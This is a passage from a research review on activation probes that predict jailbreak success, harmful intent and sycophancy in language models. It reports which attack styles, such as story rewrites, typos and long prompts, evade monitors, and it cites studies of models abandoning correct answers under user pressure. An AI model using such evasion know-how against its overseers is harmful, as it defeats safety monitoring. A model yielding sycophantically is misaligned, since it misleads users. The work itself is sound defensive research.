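When Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on the outcomes instead, using the same internal measurements from Llama, it reached an AUC of 0.930. They kept both forms of each request in the same part of the data, so the classifier could not succeed by memorizing requests. Its AUC was also 0.156 higher than that of a baseline that used the success rate of each wrapper family, so it was doing more than recognizing the type of attack. With one wrapper family left out of training, the AUC was 0.875. On a more varied set of 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, a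 large collection of jailbreaks, it was 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only word frequencies.

These results are much better than Kirch and colleagues' transfer results for the same model. But the five wrapper families are all fixed templates, and Luo and colleagues don't claim that the classifier would transfer to other styles of attack. The main test also contains only 27 successes by one judge's count and 14 by another's.

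### Calibrating a probe to abstain

A probe that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if its confidence indicates when to trust it. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last input token to predict the model's behavior before it produced any output. In their main experiments, the probes predicted the answer the model would give after reasoning through a question. Using the probe's prediction when its confidence was high, and otherwise letting the model finish, reduced computation by 65% on average across 27 datasets and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points on any of them.

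To decide when a probe is confident enough, Ashok and May draw on conformal prediction, a method for turning scores into predictions with a known error rate. The standard version sets aside n labelled prompts that the probe didn't train on. For each one it computes how badly the probe did on the true label,

sᵢ = 1 − p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p is the probability that the probe assigns. It then sorts these scores and takes

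q̂ = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score

where α is the error rate the user will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new prompt, the method keeps every label whose score is at most q̂:

C(x) = {y : 1 − p(y | x) ≤ q̂}

With 99 prompts and α = 0.1, q̂ is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.35, a label needs a probability of at least 0.65. A prompt with an 80% predicted chance of refusal gets the single label "refuse". A prompt with a 55% chance gets no label, and the system waits for the model's response.

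The method guarantees that

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

provided that the new prompt and the calibration prompts are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new prompt's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. In the example, it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest. An attacker who invents a new jailbreak after the calibration breaks this assumption, and the guarantee lapses just when a developer most needs it.

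Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers all prompts together, including any for which the method keeps both labels and so can't be wrong. If it kept both labels for 200 of 1,000 prompts, all 100 permitted errors could fall among the other 800, and the single-label predictions could be only 87.5% accurate.

The rule in Ashok and May's experiments is different. They choose the lowest confidence threshold at which the probe's predictions on the validation prompts are at least 90% correct:

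q = the smallest t such that accuracy on {i : max p(· | xᵢ) ≥ t} ≥ 0.9

This method targets the accuracy of confident predictions, which is what an early warning system needs, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover that accuracy. Choosing the lowest threshold that passes also favours thresholds that passed by chance. This bias should be small when the validation set is large, and the results on separate test data are better evidence here than the theory.

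On malicious and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, the probe made a confident prediction for 83% of prompts, and over 90% of those predictions were correct. Ashok and May had instructed the model to refuse malicious requests, so the probe may have needed little more than the model's classification of a prompt as malicious or harmless. The test also measured refusal, not whether the answers were harmful, so the results provide little evidence of how well a probe could identify the successful attacks among prompts that are all harmful.

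Other tasks were harder for the probes. When the model had to decide whether a question was answerable, they were confident on 44% of one dataset and 15% of another. They couldn't reliably predict whether an answer would be wrong, presumably because the model often lacks the knowledge needed to recognize the error. On one reading comprehension dataset, activations from the first quarter of the question predicted almost nothing, and accuracy jumped at the final tokens, which supports the usual practice of probing the last token.

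### Predicting an unsafe answer from unfinished reasoning

When a model reasons at length before answering, a monitor can read the reasoning as well as the prompt. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, compared monitors that read the reasoning text with a probe on the model's activations during that reasoning. They gave plain harmful requests to open reasoning models. Extra training in mathematics and science had weakened these models' refusals, and up to three quarters of their responses were unsafe.

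The researchers cut each chain of reasoning after every sentence, had the model answer from that point, and recorded whether the answer was safe. They took the last layer's activation at the end of each sentence, compressed it to 50 numbers, and trained a logistic regression. Their measure is F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct (precision) with the share of true cases that the monitor finds (recall):

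F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1 on three sets of harmful requests. Safe answers, the rarer outcome, count as the positive cases.

| Monitor | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses at the true rate | 27 | 24 | 33 |
| ModernBERT, a small text classifier trained for the task | 44 | 32 | 65 |
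| GPT-4.1-nano reading the reasoning | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| The benchmark's own harm classifier | 52 | 52 | 59 |
| Probe on activations | 69 | 71 | 74 |

In a smaller test with 60 examples, the probe also beat the full GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. The students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. In interviews afterwards, they mentioned relying on cues such as the length of the reasoning. The reasoning text can mislead any reader. In one case, it included statements that the request was illegal and that the model shouldn't answer, but the model's answer still contained the instructions.

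The probe's lead over text classifiers was smaller on other models. On a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Llama-8B, a harm classifier applied paragraph by paragraph had a larger area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that covers every possible cut-off, than the probe (61 against 54). The two did about equally well on a model distilled into Qwen-7B (53 for both).

Chan and colleagues also tested how early in the chain of reasoning the probe could predict the final answer. Its F1 score rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end, and it needed roughly half of the reasoning to become reliable. Probes trained only on complete reasoning predicted the answer far in advance better than probes trained specifically to do so. The researchers take this as a sign that whether the model will comply or refuse is often settled early, and that the rest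 of the reasoning elaborates on that choice.

The probe scored 50 from the prompt alone, before the model did any reasoning, well above the 27 that random guessing would give. But the requests were undisguised, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probe would also work on jailbreaks.

### Where in the model the signal lies

Studies differ on which layers are best for prediction. The probes of Kirch and colleagues became slightly more accurate with depth. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) found that the signal was strongest at intermediate layers and faded at the last one. These results may not conflict, because the second study used a different measurement, the model's uncertainty about the next token across the prompt, and used it to detect jailbreak attempts whether or not they succeed. *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features* (Das, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found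 that the groups of features most able to produce harmful output in a small Gemma model were concentrated in its middle and later layers.

A layer whose activations predict jailbreaks well may not help cause them. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained classifiers on individual layers of eight models to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts, and they warn that good separation doesn't establish causation. To test causation, they took a version of Llama-3.1-8B without its safety training and skipped the layers where the jailbreak signal was strongest. This blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. Skipping random layers would be a useful baseline.

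*MechAudit-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, suggests that looking for one best layer is a mistake. It tested 40 attack methods on five open models. The methods included ordinary jailbreaks, instructions hidden in documents, poisoned databases, and triggers planted during training. The layer with the largest change varied between models and attacks, but the pattern across all layers was more stable. A classifier using that pattern assigned attack methods absent from its training data to the right one of eight categories 82.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

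Guo and colleagues also built a detector that reads activations at the last prompt token across many layers and compares them with those from harmless prompts. It caught 81.1% of attacks by methods it hadn't trained on and wrongly flagged 0.70% of harmless prompts. When a whole category was left out of training, it still caught 78.1%. These detection rates are high for unseen attacks, but nobody had designed the attacks to evade the detector.

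However, they measure whether the model was exposed to an attack, not whether the attack succeeded. Between 18% and 49% of the attacks worked, depending on the model, so even a perfect attack detector would flag more failed attacks than successful ones on every model. That may be fine for a developer who wants to find attackers, but it doesn't help one who wants to know which attacks the model is vulnerable to.

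### Features that go quiet under a jailbreak

A jailbreak might work by adding something to a model's activations, such as a persona, or by removing something that would normally lead to refusal. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak. They looked only at the tokens of the request itself, so the words were identical and only the surrounding context differed. For each pair i and each sparse autoencoder feature f, they computed

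d = average activation in the plain request − average activation of the same tokens in the jailbreak

They kept the features whose differences were consistently above or below zero, correcting for the tens of thousands of tests, and ranked them by

R_f = |median(d)| / (standard deviation(d) + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This ranking favours features that shift by a similar amount in most pairs over those that shift enormously in a few.

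In Llama-3.1-8B, all of the top 25 features were weaker in the jailbreaks than in the plain requests, and 19 never activated in the jailbreaks. The top feature, which responds to text about legal limits on speech and assembly, fell from an average of 11.9 in the plain requests to 2.7 in the jailbreaks. Assogba and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that are active in the original request rather than introducing new ones.

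The features are hard to interpret. Their automatically generated labels mention musicians, health drinks and Java classes, yet 11 of the top 12 have an average strength between 10.7 and 11.2 on the plain requests. Features with unrelated meanings would not normally be so similar. They may share a cause unrelated to harm, such as the request coming at the start of the prompt when it has no wrapper. Putting the same requests inside harmless text of similar length would show how much of the suppression is specific to jailbreaks. The analysis also covers only one model, and the researchers chose the features without regard to whether each attack had succeeded.

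Restoring suppressed features made models safer, which suggests that at least some of those features matter. Assogba and colleagues usually had to adjust tens or hundreds of features to get a strong effect, so a monitor that tracks only the top one or two would probably miss a lot.

### One mechanism or many

Kirch and colleagues' probes failed on unseen attacks, and they take this as evidence that different jailbreaks depend on different features. If all jailbreaks worked in the same way, a probe trained on some attacks would also detect new ones. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) reached almost the opposite conclusion from seven attack methods and five models.

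He et al. trained probes to separate safe prompts from harmful ones, then identified which output words each probe's direction favoured. This gave them one set of words associated with agreeing and another with refusing. They then measured how much each model component contributed to these words. Jailbreaks consistently weakened the components that promote refusal and strengthened those that promote agreement, and the size of this shift correlated with the probe's safety score for the prompt.

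Some of this consistency is unavoidable, because a successful jailbreak usually produces an answer that opens with agreement, so the components that produce refusals must have contributed less to it. The attacks therefore share this last step, but they could reach it in different ways, as the persona, rewording and code attacks did in the study by Chua and colleagues.

Newer models also vary in how their harmful answers begin. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares the likely openings of a model's reply before and after nine kinds of attack. In Gemma 4, 76% of the harmful openings were not among the candidates measured for the plain request. In Qwen 3.8, 57% were among those candidates but became risky only in the context of the attack. Gemma 3 showed a mixture, and in 19% of its cases the opening was already risky for the plain request. These categories don't explain why the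 openings changed, but they suggest that the same attacks can work differently on different models.

Defences that transfer between attacks are the best evidence that jailbreaks share a mechanism. Assogba and colleagues chose their features using five attacks that wrap a request in a template, and the same features helped against attacks that rewrite the request entirely. Against the PAIR attack, the researchers raised Llama-3.1-8B's safety score from 0.17 to 0.67 on a scale of 0 to 1, with no measure of general ability allowed to fall by more than 0.25. Under the same limit, Gemma-2 9B's score rose only from 0.19 to 0.34.

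This doesn't settle the question, because a defence can block an attack without reversing what the attack did. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse even harmless requests by adding one direction to their activations, and an intervention that raises refusal in general would work against many unrelated jailbreaks. Better prediction on unseen attacks would be stronger evidence, but results so far depend on what is being predicted. Guo and colleagues' detector transfers well, but it predicts whether an attack is under way, not whether it will succeed. Luo and colleagues' classifier does predict success, and it transfers between families of templates. Kirch and colleagues' probes were tested on predicting success across a wider range of attack styles, and they mostly failed on styles they hadn't been trained on.

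The most plausible reading is that jailbreaks have much in common as unusual inputs and when the model starts to comply, but differ in between. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and argues for explaining each jailbreak separately, since the concepts may vary greatly between examples. If so, even a probe for a single type of attack would have to cover several mechanisms.

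Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed a universal feature. In their held-out tests, they trained each probe on only nine attack types and, for most models, on few successful attacks. A clearer test would train success probes on 5, 10, 20 and 40 attack types, with the same total number of examples each time, and measure AUC on attack types left out of training. If AUC kept rising as attack types were added, the attacks would have to share something that predicts success. If it stayed near 0.5, a developer would need new labelled examples for every new kind of attack.

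## Whether activation probes read harmful intent or wording

A probe that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones may be detecting harm or any other difference between the two sets. Researchers usually take the harmful prompts from one collection and the harmless ones from another, and the collections also differ in topic, sentence form and punctuation. A probe that has learned those differences will miss harmful requests written in another style and flag harmless ones that resemble the harmful prompts it was trained on.

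### The case that probes learn wording

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that safety probes generally detect wording rather than harmful intent. They trained a support vector machine on each model's last-layer activation at the last token of the prompt. Accuracy was above 98% on test prompts from the same collections as the training prompts.

They then tested the probes on three new datasets. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, and Dolly contains only harmless ones. The harmless training prompts had come from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the probes classified correctly for three of the seven models.

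| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 7.5 | 15.2 | 94.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 79.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 85.6 |
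| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 94.6 |

No probe for any of the seven models recognized more than 31% of HarmBench or 44% of AdvBench.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues compared them with naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences. The classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, and mostly above 95%. The researchers also had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in the harmful prompts while keeping the grammar, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

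The last test used the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them as harmful. Using other layers or other kinds of classifier made little difference. Yet when the researchers asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time on each of four datasets. The models could evidently recognize harm, but the probes had not learned to detect it from the models' activations.

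### What a fixed threshold hides

Poor accuracy on new prompts can come from a misplaced threshold, which may explain some of Kirch and colleagues' low scores on unseen attacks. A support vector machine puts the threshold at zero. Suppose harmless prompts score about −3 and the harmful training prompts about +3, but every prompt in a new harmful collection scores −1. Accuracy on that collection is 0%, but the AUC is 1 because every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one. Moving the threshold to −2 would make the probe classify all of these prompts correctly.

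Wang and colleagues give no AUC, but their results on Dolly provide some information about how well the probes rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. At the same threshold, the Llama-3.1-70B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval flagged 13.0% of the harmful HarmBench prompts and 14.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged Dolly more often than HarmBench. An equal shift in the scores of all the new prompts could not have caused this, because it would have left the ranking intact.

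Still, results at one threshold put only loose limits on the AUC. If a share t of the harmful prompts and a share f of the harmless ones score above the threshold, then

t(1 − f) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

because t(1 − f) of the pairs must be in the right order and f(1 − t) must be in the wrong order. For the Llama-3.1-70B probe, this gives an AUC anywhere between 0.11 and 0.87.

The training data may explain why some probes did worse than chance at this threshold. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, so a probe can separate them by classifying questions as harmful. It would then miss the harmful commands in AdvBench and flag the harmless questions in Dolly. This would support the claim that the probes read wording, but the cause would be this pair of datasets rather than probing itself.

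The threshold objection is weakest against the paraphrase experiment. The cleaned and paraphrased prompts have the same harmless content and were classified with the same probe and threshold, so rewording alone must have moved most of them across the threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B and AdvBench, paraphrasing raised the share classified as harmless from 21% to 96%. However, Wang and colleagues don't report paraphrasing the harmful prompts to check whether their scores fall as far.

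On their own, the cleaned prompts show that phrasing can be enough to trigger the probe, but the probe may still have scored the bomb prompt far above the bread prompt. The XSTest result has the same limitation because it reports false alarms without the scores of comparable harmful prompts. The word-count comparison doesn't depend on a shifted threshold, but it covers only familiar data. It shows that word counts are enough to pass the usual test, but not whether the probes rely on them.

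### What an AUC shows

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) measured how well a direction in a model's activations ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. In each of 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, he fitted a direction to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. For each activation dimension, he used the largest value across all the prompt's tokens rather than the value at the last token. On held-out harmful prompts from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, the average AUC was 0.96 against Alpaca prompts and about 0.98 against the safe XSTest prompts.

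So a probe can rank new harmful prompts well, at least with this way of reading activations. Its performance also doesn't depend on the model's refusals. The AUC stayed within 0.003 of its original value in versions of the models that other people had modified to remove the refusal direction.

A probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts may not be ranking them by harm. In Llorente-Saguer's data, every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so a classifier using only the final punctuation had an AUC above 0.99. He removed the punctuation before fitting anything, but a probe trained on these two sets without that step could score almost perfectly by detecting full stops. He also found that taking the maximum over tokens and using the last token gave directions about 73 degrees apart, although both separated the prompts well. He concludes that the direction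 a probe finds is specific to how it reads activations and may not be the feature the model uses.

### Matched wording

A stricter test keeps the topic and phrasing nearly constant and changes what the user wants to do. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, had language models write pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, and reviewed all 450 pairs by hand. One request might ask for help adapting a malicious program for unauthorized use, and the other for help analysing it during an authorized investigation. For five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, he fitted probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, using a method close to Llorente-Saguer's. He also trained text-only classifiers that counted words or short character strings. The table gives their AUCs.

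| Predictor | AdvBench against XSTest | 70 matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.996 to 0.999 | 0.701 to 0.860 |
| Text-only classifiers | 0.976 to 0.987 | 0.535 to 0.567 |

The text-only classifiers scored almost perfectly on the broad test, even though the harmless prompts in XSTest contain alarming words. A high AUC on that test is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects harm. On the matched pairs, the text-only classifiers did little better than guessing, while the probes kept much of their performance. The probes must have been detecting something more than the words and phrases that the text-only classifiers learned.

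The probes scored the harmful request higher than the legitimate one in 83% to 93% of the matched pairs. But a legitimate request about malware could still score higher than a harmful request about something else, so no single threshold worked well. The thresholds set on the original data caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using the pairs, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%. A shifted threshold explains some of the failure, but the request's topic also strongly affects the score.

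Other kinds of probe made the opposite mistake and missed many harmful requests. Logistic regression, a nonlinear support vector machine and a small neural network, all trained on the same broad data, caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests, though they blocked no more than 21% of the legitimate ones.

The activations contain the distinction between harmful and harmless intent. Probes that Schwarz trained on some of the matched pairs reached an AUC of 0.98 or more on the others, and 0.93 to 0.98 on two further sets of pairs. Text-only classifiers trained the same way reached 0.87 to 0.96, so the pairs still contained verbal cues. Some cues are unavoidable because a user has to express a harmful purpose in words. A probe's practical value depends on whether the cues it learned also appear in other people's harmful requests.

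### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested this with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. They included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material such as emails or web pages. In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher splits all the prompts at random, so every dataset appears in both the training and the test data. Fomin instead trained a probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset:

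resultᵢ = performance on Dᵢ of a probe trained on all datasets except Dᵢ

Pooling the predictions for all the left-out datasets gave these AUCs:

| Model | Cross-validation | One dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Most of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could label their examples correctly just by recognizing the dataset. A classifier trained on sparse autoencoder features identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

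Detection rates varied widely around the averages. The Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench when each dataset was left out of training. When Fomin left out both, accuracy on the two together fell from 71% to 45%, so training on each had been helping the probe recognize the other. Leaving out one dataset can therefore overestimate performance if a similar dataset stays in the training data. The Llama-3.1-8B probe detected 99% of one set of injection attacks on AI agents, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe detected 0%.

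The best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Pooling the scores of differently trained probes lowers the AUC if one probe's scores run higher than another's, so part of the 8 to 16 points may reflect shifted scores. But the probes also ranked examples poorly within some datasets. Among the datasets that contained both classes, the AUC ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655, with the lowest value for instructions hidden in emails, code and tables.

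Fomin also looked for the shortcuts. On Llama, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted autoencoder features lost at least half their weight when he left out one particular dataset. Removing those 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features took their place. He tried seven standard ways of reducing a classifier's dependence on its sources, and none came close to closing the gap. He therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts he found cause it. Removing the directions that best identified the datasets made the probes slightly worse, which suggests that the signals for source and malice overlap.

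### Asking the model to classify the prompt

If a model can recognize harm when asked, asking might also make its activations easier to read. Tillman and Mossing introduced this idea, called prompted probing, with GPT-4o, and David and Fomin (2026) tested it a year later in *Prompted to Discriminate*. David and Fomin appended a short instruction to the user's message, telling the model to classify the message, and trained the probe on the activation at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the model's answer to the user stays the same.

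They used 13 datasets, leaving out one at a time. To reduce the pooling problem, they compared the malicious prompts in each dataset with one shared set of benign prompts. The table gives the average change in AUC, in points, for five of the additions they tried.

| Text added after the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
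| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The instruction to classify prompts as malicious or benign improved detection in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. On HarmBench, it raised the Llama probe's AUC from 0.81 to 0.91. Even without the instruction, the probe ranked harmful prompts above benign ones much better than the 43% detection rate Fomin reported for a similar probe would suggest, although its ranking was still considerably degraded.

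The labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", although nothing told the model what they meant. The gain in ranking therefore can't come from those two words, or from the model expressing a verdict on harm as a label. More likely, an instruction to classify makes the model gather information about the prompt at the point where the probe reads it. That information could include style as well as harm. In Gemma, the directions separating malicious from benign prompts in different datasets were nearly perpendicular without an instruction, but closely aligned with an instruction to classify (average cosine similarity rose from 0.18 to 0.90). This shows that the datasets came to share a direction, but it doesn't show what that direction represents.

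The real labels did help when David and Fomin limited false alarms to 1% of benign prompts. On Llama, the real labels raised the share of attacks caught by about 20 points, while the labels A and B lowered it by 8. This is modest evidence that the model's concept of malice helps detection, although results at such a strict threshold are noisy. The researchers explicitly do not claim that their probe reads harmfulness. Testing the same instructions on matched pairs would be a more direct way to find out whether it does.

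Both researchers work at Zenity, a security company, so they have an interest in finding that such monitors can work. Fomin's earlier, much less favorable results also came from Zenity.

### Probes in a commercial product

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that now monitor Gemini, Google's main language model. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, set the thresholds on separate validation data, and then tested the probes on inputs that differed from the training data in several ways. The table gives the probes' error rates in percent and, for comparison, those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text and gave a verdict.

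| Error | Averaged linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed short attacks | 14 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99 | 88 | 3 | 6 |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63 | 36 | 26 | 14 |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 70 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 48 | 43 | 42 | 21 |
| Flagged harmless security questions | 11 | 10 | 7 | 14 |

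The failure on long prompts has little to do with wording. The linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. If 100 tokens of an attack score +10 each and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. The selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

score = maxₜ (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), with both sums over the ten tokens ending at t

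Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is the weight the probe has learned to give it. The attack now determines the result no matter how much code surrounds it. This change reduced the share of attacks missed in long prompts to 3%, without any long prompts in the training data. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but raised the cost of training 22-fold. A probe can therefore fail on new data because of how it combines tokens, even if the signal in each token is sound.

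The harmless security questions are a better test of intent because they closely resemble attacks. For example, one asks how attackers carried out a well-known data breach. The selected probe flagged only 7% of these questions, half as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues had included similar questions in the training data, which fits Schwarz's finding that probes can learn the distinction from examples on the same topic.

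But when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42%, compared with 9% of the plain attacks. A second model had checked that the rewritten prompts still drew harmful responses, so the higher miss rate came from the story format. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better, but still missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues found that passing the probe's least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

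### Controls for any predictor

A text-only baseline takes little work. The researcher trains a word-count classifier on the same labels as the probe and tests both on the same prompts. The comparison has to include new data because both can be almost perfect on familiar data. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), for instance, the text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.640 on OR-Bench, a dataset not used to train either method, while the probes had AUCs of 0.669 to 0.840. Prompt length and final punctuation need separate checks, since either can reveal the source of a prompt.

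Matched-wording tests need to check that a probe's score changes when the purpose changes but the text stays similar, as in pairs like Schwarz's, and that it stays the same when only the wording changes, as in paraphrases and prompts with typos. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typos can break probes, and the probe it studies had a cross-validated AUC of 0.998. Researchers can also combine matched wording with a text-only baseline. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tests both probes and word counts on real attacks and clean versions of the same material.

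A test on held-out sources should leave out a whole dataset and any others built in the same way. If the aim is to predict which jailbreaks succeed, it should also leave out whole attack types. The researcher should fix the threshold before seeing the new data, then report both the AUC and the error rates at that threshold. If the AUC is good but the error rates are poor, the probe may only need recalibrating on a sample of the new prompts. If the AUC is also poor, the probe needs different training data or a different way of reading the activations.

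## Predicting when a model will be sycophantic

A request for dangerous instructions is harmful whatever the model answers, so developers can use a probe to look for the harm in the prompt. Sycophancy is harder to locate because the same reply, "Yes, that's right", is sycophantic only when the user is wrong. In most studies, researchers therefore ask the model each question twice, once neutrally and once with social pressure added, and count the answers that change to agree with the user. The pressure is a condition that developers can look for in advance.

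### Conditions visible in the conversation

One such condition is a belief stated along with the question. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen et al., 2026) gave six models about 3,000 questions with checkable answers, then repeated each question with a wrong answer suggested either by the user or by a Stanford professor the user cited. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The table shows how often models switched to the suggested answer after answering correctly without it.

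| Model | User's belief, direct answer | Cited expert, direct answer | User's belief, with reasoning | Cited expert, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 16% | 17% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 22% | 50% | 14% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 77% | 24% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 51% | 25% | 18% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38% | 84% | 8% | 21% |

The cited expert had more influence than the user on every model except Llama. The experiment didn't include users who claim to be experts themselves, and they may influence models differently. All six models are old, so the differences between conditions are more useful than the rates.

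Models also tend to be more sycophantic when they don't know the answer. In 23 of the 24 combinations of model, suggestion and answering mode, models adopted the suggestion more often when their original answer had been wrong. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model almost never agreed with a wrong sum when it knew the right answer, but 49.8% of its answers agreed with a user's misinformation on questions that people often get wrong, where the study didn't check what the model knew.

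Pushback after a correct answer is another condition. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues introduced a test in which the user responds to an answer by asking "Are you sure?". Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, used a version of it on two small models and measured how many correct answers they gave up:

| Question set | Gemma-3 4B | Llama-3.2 3B |
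|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 41% | 52% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 52% | 64% |
| ARC (school science) | 52% | 53% |

Pushback also corrects some mistakes. On TruthfulQA, Gemma went from right to wrong on 21% of all questions and from wrong to right on 11%. A predictor given only the pushback can predict how likely the model is to change its answer, but not whether the change will be for the worse.

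The effect of pushback also depends on what the disagreement is about. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested two models on conversations in which a user states a false fact or a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user flatly rejects the reply. When unclear responses are excluded, Gemma-3 12B gave in on 74% of the facts and 26% of the opinions, while Llama-3.1-8B gave in on 34% of the facts and 44% of the opinions. Another model had written the assistant's first reply, so neither tested model had taken the initial position itself.

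Feng and colleagues, by contrast, found all six of their models more sycophantic on subjective questions, such as everyday moral dilemmas. Part of that gap may come from the format, because their subjective questions typically offer two positions, and a model that changes its answer for any reason can only switch to the suggested one. With four options, it could also switch to one that nobody suggested.

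There is less evidence on emotional stakes, because studies that include them rarely report the rate of sycophancy with and without them. The closest figures come from real conversations with about 639,000 users, sampled by Anthropic in March and April 2026, in which Claude had high rates of sycophancy on relationships and spirituality. But people who ask about a relationship may be upset, may argue back, and usually ask questions without a checkable answer, and rates by topic can't separate the effects of these conditions. The rates also change with training. Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance.

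### Building and testing a sycophancy probe

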